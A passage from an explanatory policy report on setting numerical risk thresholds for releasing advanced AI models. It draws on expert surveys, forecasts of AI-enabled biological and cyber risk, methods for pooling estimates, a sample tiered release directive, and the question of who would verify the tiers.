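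They don't expect probabilities to work for every risk. They would use them for cyberattacks, where there are records of past incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where numerical estimates aren't possible, they would define tiers by scenarios, or by capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

### What experts think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 of 379 invited experts rated 98 statements in September and October 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most of those invited belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were AI researchers.

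| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a system | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
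| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were much surer that thresholds should be verifiable than that they should be numerical, and nearly a third were neutral about making them numerical. Their mean rating was zero on whether to avoid a strict rule, such as banning the release of any system above a risk threshold.

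Private-sector respondents were less keen on the indirect approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. They gave it a mean rating of −0.08, compared with 0.70 from everyone else. Companies may know better than others how poor the estimates are, or they may dislike a rule that would restrict them. Only about a fifth of respondents were from the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants volunteered that they might not be.

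### Estimates that already exist

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again assuming that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained various abilities.

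| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A limit borrowed from another industry would be useless here. Koessler and colleagues cite limits from several industries and countries on the annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 12,000 times the most lenient of these limits. They mostly apply to a single activity or site, whereas the forecast covers the whole world, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

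*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people who could make a dangerous virus and avoid being stopped by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. If AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan, the estimate would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Eleven reviewers who made their own estimates had a median of 0.6%. If a tier began at 1%, Righetti's central estimate would be at the threshold and the reviewers' median would be below it.

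MIT FutureTech, a research group, covered 24 AI risks in a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. They considered one future with no new safeguards and another with cost-effective ones. Spreading points makes experts think about the whole range of outcomes, but it works poorly for rare disasters, because an expert who uses whole points can't give a probability between zero and 1% over five years, or about 0.2% a year. The levels are also wide, with "severe" covering anything from mass casualties to a million deaths. There is also a gap between levels, since "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion.

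*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Nine experts estimated how these factors would change for one kind of attack as AI scored better on two tests of hacking skill. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The researchers then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to get a range for the total damage.

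In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the risk. The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain about it, so an agency that used them to save money might assign lower tiers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which experts couldn't see from a word such as "High".

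Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply a similar calculation to set a minimum threshold for all companies. They found it workable for cyberattacks, though they chose many of the inputs themselves, and found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support a number. Even the current damage from cybercrime is uncertain. One estimate of worldwide damage is $500 billion a year, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A model that raised cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion of harm on the first figure and $166 million on the second, so whether it exceeded a limit of $1 billion a year would depend on which baseline was used.

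### Combining the experts' estimates

Suppose five experts estimate the annual risk from a model at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 8%, and the top tier begins at 1%. An agency could combine the estimates using the median, the ordinary mean or the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product). The table shows the result of each method, and how it changes if the most worried expert says 2% instead of 8% or isn't on the panel.

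| Method | All five experts | 8% becomes 2% | Without the 8% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| Geometric mean | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Only the mean puts the model in the top tier, and it does so because of one person's forecast. Whoever chose the panel could have changed the tier by inviting someone else instead.

There is still a good argument for the mean. If the agency thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of a disaster is the average of the five probabilities, which is the number the cost-loss rule needs. With the median, the agency would make the same decision whether the most worried expert said 2% or 80%. But the experts may not be equally credible, and they could easily be wrong by several percentage points about an event that has never happened. The median and the geometric mean protect the agency from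 one wild estimate, but they also weaken a warning that might be correct.

Real forecasters disagree as widely as those in this example. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median probability of a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. If one forecaster in ten had said 10%, the mean would have been at least 1%.

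An agency therefore has to choose its averaging method before it sees the estimates, because otherwise it can choose whichever method produces the tier it wants.

### Why the record can't settle it

A weather agency could find out which expert to trust by waiting, but waiting barely helps with rare disasters. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without an event is 0.997¹⁰, or 97.0%. If the risk is 1%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. Ten years without an event therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.970/0.904, or about 1.07. Reaching a factor of ten would take about 327 such years.

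A disaster would be more informative, but would still favour the 1% estimate by a factor of only 3.3. The AI systems, safeguards and attackers also change from year to year, so the years aren't repetitions of the same experiment.

Scores don't solve this problem. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.3% increases their expected penalty by only 0.000049. If no events occur, no score, including FIRM, can distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

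### Scoring nearer events

The usual reply is to score the same forecasters on things that happen sooner, such as test results, laboratory trials and minor incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this twice for biological risk, and the forecasters erred in opposite directions.

In the first study, most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In the second, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025.

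| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Generalists with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with lab work. Adjusting forecasts to correct one error would make the other worse. The lab result is also a weak basis for grading forecasters, since those percentages represent about five successes in one group and four in the other.

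Scores on near-term events are still useful because they give forecasters a reason to be careful and help identify anyone who is badly wrong about what AI can do. The virologists' knowledge of the work didn't make them good at predicting how novices would perform, so an agency shouldn't fill its panel with specialists alone. This finding is tentative because there were only 17 virologists.

A forecaster can predict every test correctly and still be wrong about the steps from a test to a disaster, which nobody scores. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so choosing the best forecasters would not have settled which tier applied.

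Learning the trial's result didn't change opinions much either. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The two studies' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI did match them, and a later panel still put the risk at 0.3%. The panels had different members, and the second counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people, which should have raised its estimate. Perhaps people find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened and no disaster has followed. An agency that had used the first study to set a capability threshold at matching the virologists would have acted on a fivefold increase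 in risk that the later panel didn't forecast.

### A possible directive

A forecast directive for AI could still work if it specified everything that forecasters could otherwise choose. For example, it could define the event as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people within a year. Each member of a panel would estimate the probability of this event if the developer released the model with a named set of safeguards, and again if the developer didn't release it. The average difference between the two estimates would determine the tier.

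| Added annual probability | Tier | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 percentage points | Standard | Release the model generally |
| 0.05 to just under 0.5 points | Restricted | Release it to vetted users |
| 0.5 points or more | Hold | Add safeguards and apply again |

The cost-loss rule can set the thresholds. If delaying a model for a year cost society $5 billion and the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, delay would be worthwhile when the added probability of the epidemic exceeded 0.5 percentage points. People will dispute both dollar figures, but at least the figures are explicit.

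We can apply the rule to the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts, treating them as if they described a single model. AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus would add 0.95 points, so it would be on Hold. With safeguards, it would add 0.1 points and be Restricted. But part of that reduction comes from a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders. The directive has to specify whether a developer may count protection provided by others, and what happens to the tier if the law is repealed.

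An assessor independent of the developer would choose the panel, combine the estimates and announce the tier. The developer would supply test results and could publish objections, but would have no vote. Neither the assessor nor the panel's members should depend on the developer for business or fees, just as credit rating agencies should not depend on the issuers they rate.

### Shading, safeguards and false precision

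Forecasters' independence matters more here than in weather forecasting, because scoring does almost nothing to deter misreporting. A forecaster who believes the added risk is 0.55 percentage points but reports 0.45 moves the model from Hold to Restricted. This adds only one millionth to the forecaster's expected Brier score, while the change in tier could be worth billions of dollars to the developer.

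Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different person estimate each step towards an attack, so that nobody can easily see how to obtain a particular tier. This weakens the motive to shade estimates, but it makes a shared bias more harmful. If five assessors each underestimate their step by a tenth, the product falls by 41%. An honest estimate of 0.8 points would become 0.47, and the model would leave the Hold tier. Someone would need to check the combined figure against an overall estimate by people who had seen all the steps.

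Safeguards create a subtler problem because the forecast can change the risk it describes. Suppose forecasters think the risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, and expect a high forecast to lead to safeguards. If asked only how likely an epidemic is, they could honestly say 0.4%. An assessor who applied the directive to that number might decide that no safeguards were necessary, leaving the risk at 1.25%. The panel must therefore give a separate estimate for each set of safeguards, as it does in the illustration. Only one set will be used, so nobody can score the estimates for the others.

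The third difficulty is false precision. A figure such as 0.47 points looks like a measurement, although the expert estimates behind it may differ by a factor of 200. Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers at the borders between tiers, and wider buffers where the estimates are less certain or the harm is greater. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) also advises a margin of safety below any unacceptable level.

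With estimates this uncertain, a buffer can be wide enough to cover the whole scale. The top of Righetti's range is about 13 times his central estimate. If the assessor used the top of a similar range, a model with a central estimate of 0.04 points would count as 0.52 and go from Standard straight to Hold. The numerical rule would then work much like a "cannot rule out" rule.

A buffer can also count the same caution twice, because an average over the whole panel already includes the experts who fear the worst. A forecaster who rounds up "to be safe" has the same effect. A buffer makes more sense as a defence against forecasters shading their estimates, or when the panel is likely to have missed whole routes to harm.

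These problems are less serious if forecasts only help to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The panel could then make its forecasts before any particular model was waiting for release, when nobody knew which company would gain from a lower figure. Evaluators would apply the threshold to each model, and the panel would meet again when a trial or an incident changed the evidence. The published tier would still depend on a capability, but outsiders could see the probability that justified it.

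### Who would check the tiers?

The experts in the 2024 survey preferred accredited third parties (mean rating 1.28) to government bodies (0.89) and AI companies (0.79) for verifying whether a system had crossed a threshold. When the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors, the mean rating for third parties fell to 0.46, so accreditation evidently mattered to the experts.

An outside assessor would also need information that no single organisation has. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them. Governments know more about which groups might attempt an attack and how well prepared the country is. Caputo and colleagues suggest that public AI security institutes supply the information governments hold. A private auditor without access to government intelligence could check a developer's tests but would have to guess the number of attackers, one of the inputs experts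 found hardest to estimate.

Current commitments and laws give such an assessor little to apply. In 2024, 16 AI developers promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the text lets them base these on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. OpenAI's outside assessors still have to use its verbal definitions of High and Critical. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on their own private tests, so a third party can't easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

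Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define the size of harm more specifically. According to Anterola and colleagues, they require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. Two auditors could agree that a model had a 0.1% chance per year of helping cause a $1 billion attack and still disagree about whether the company had done enough. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that auditors could check now, but they acknowledge that enforcement would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.
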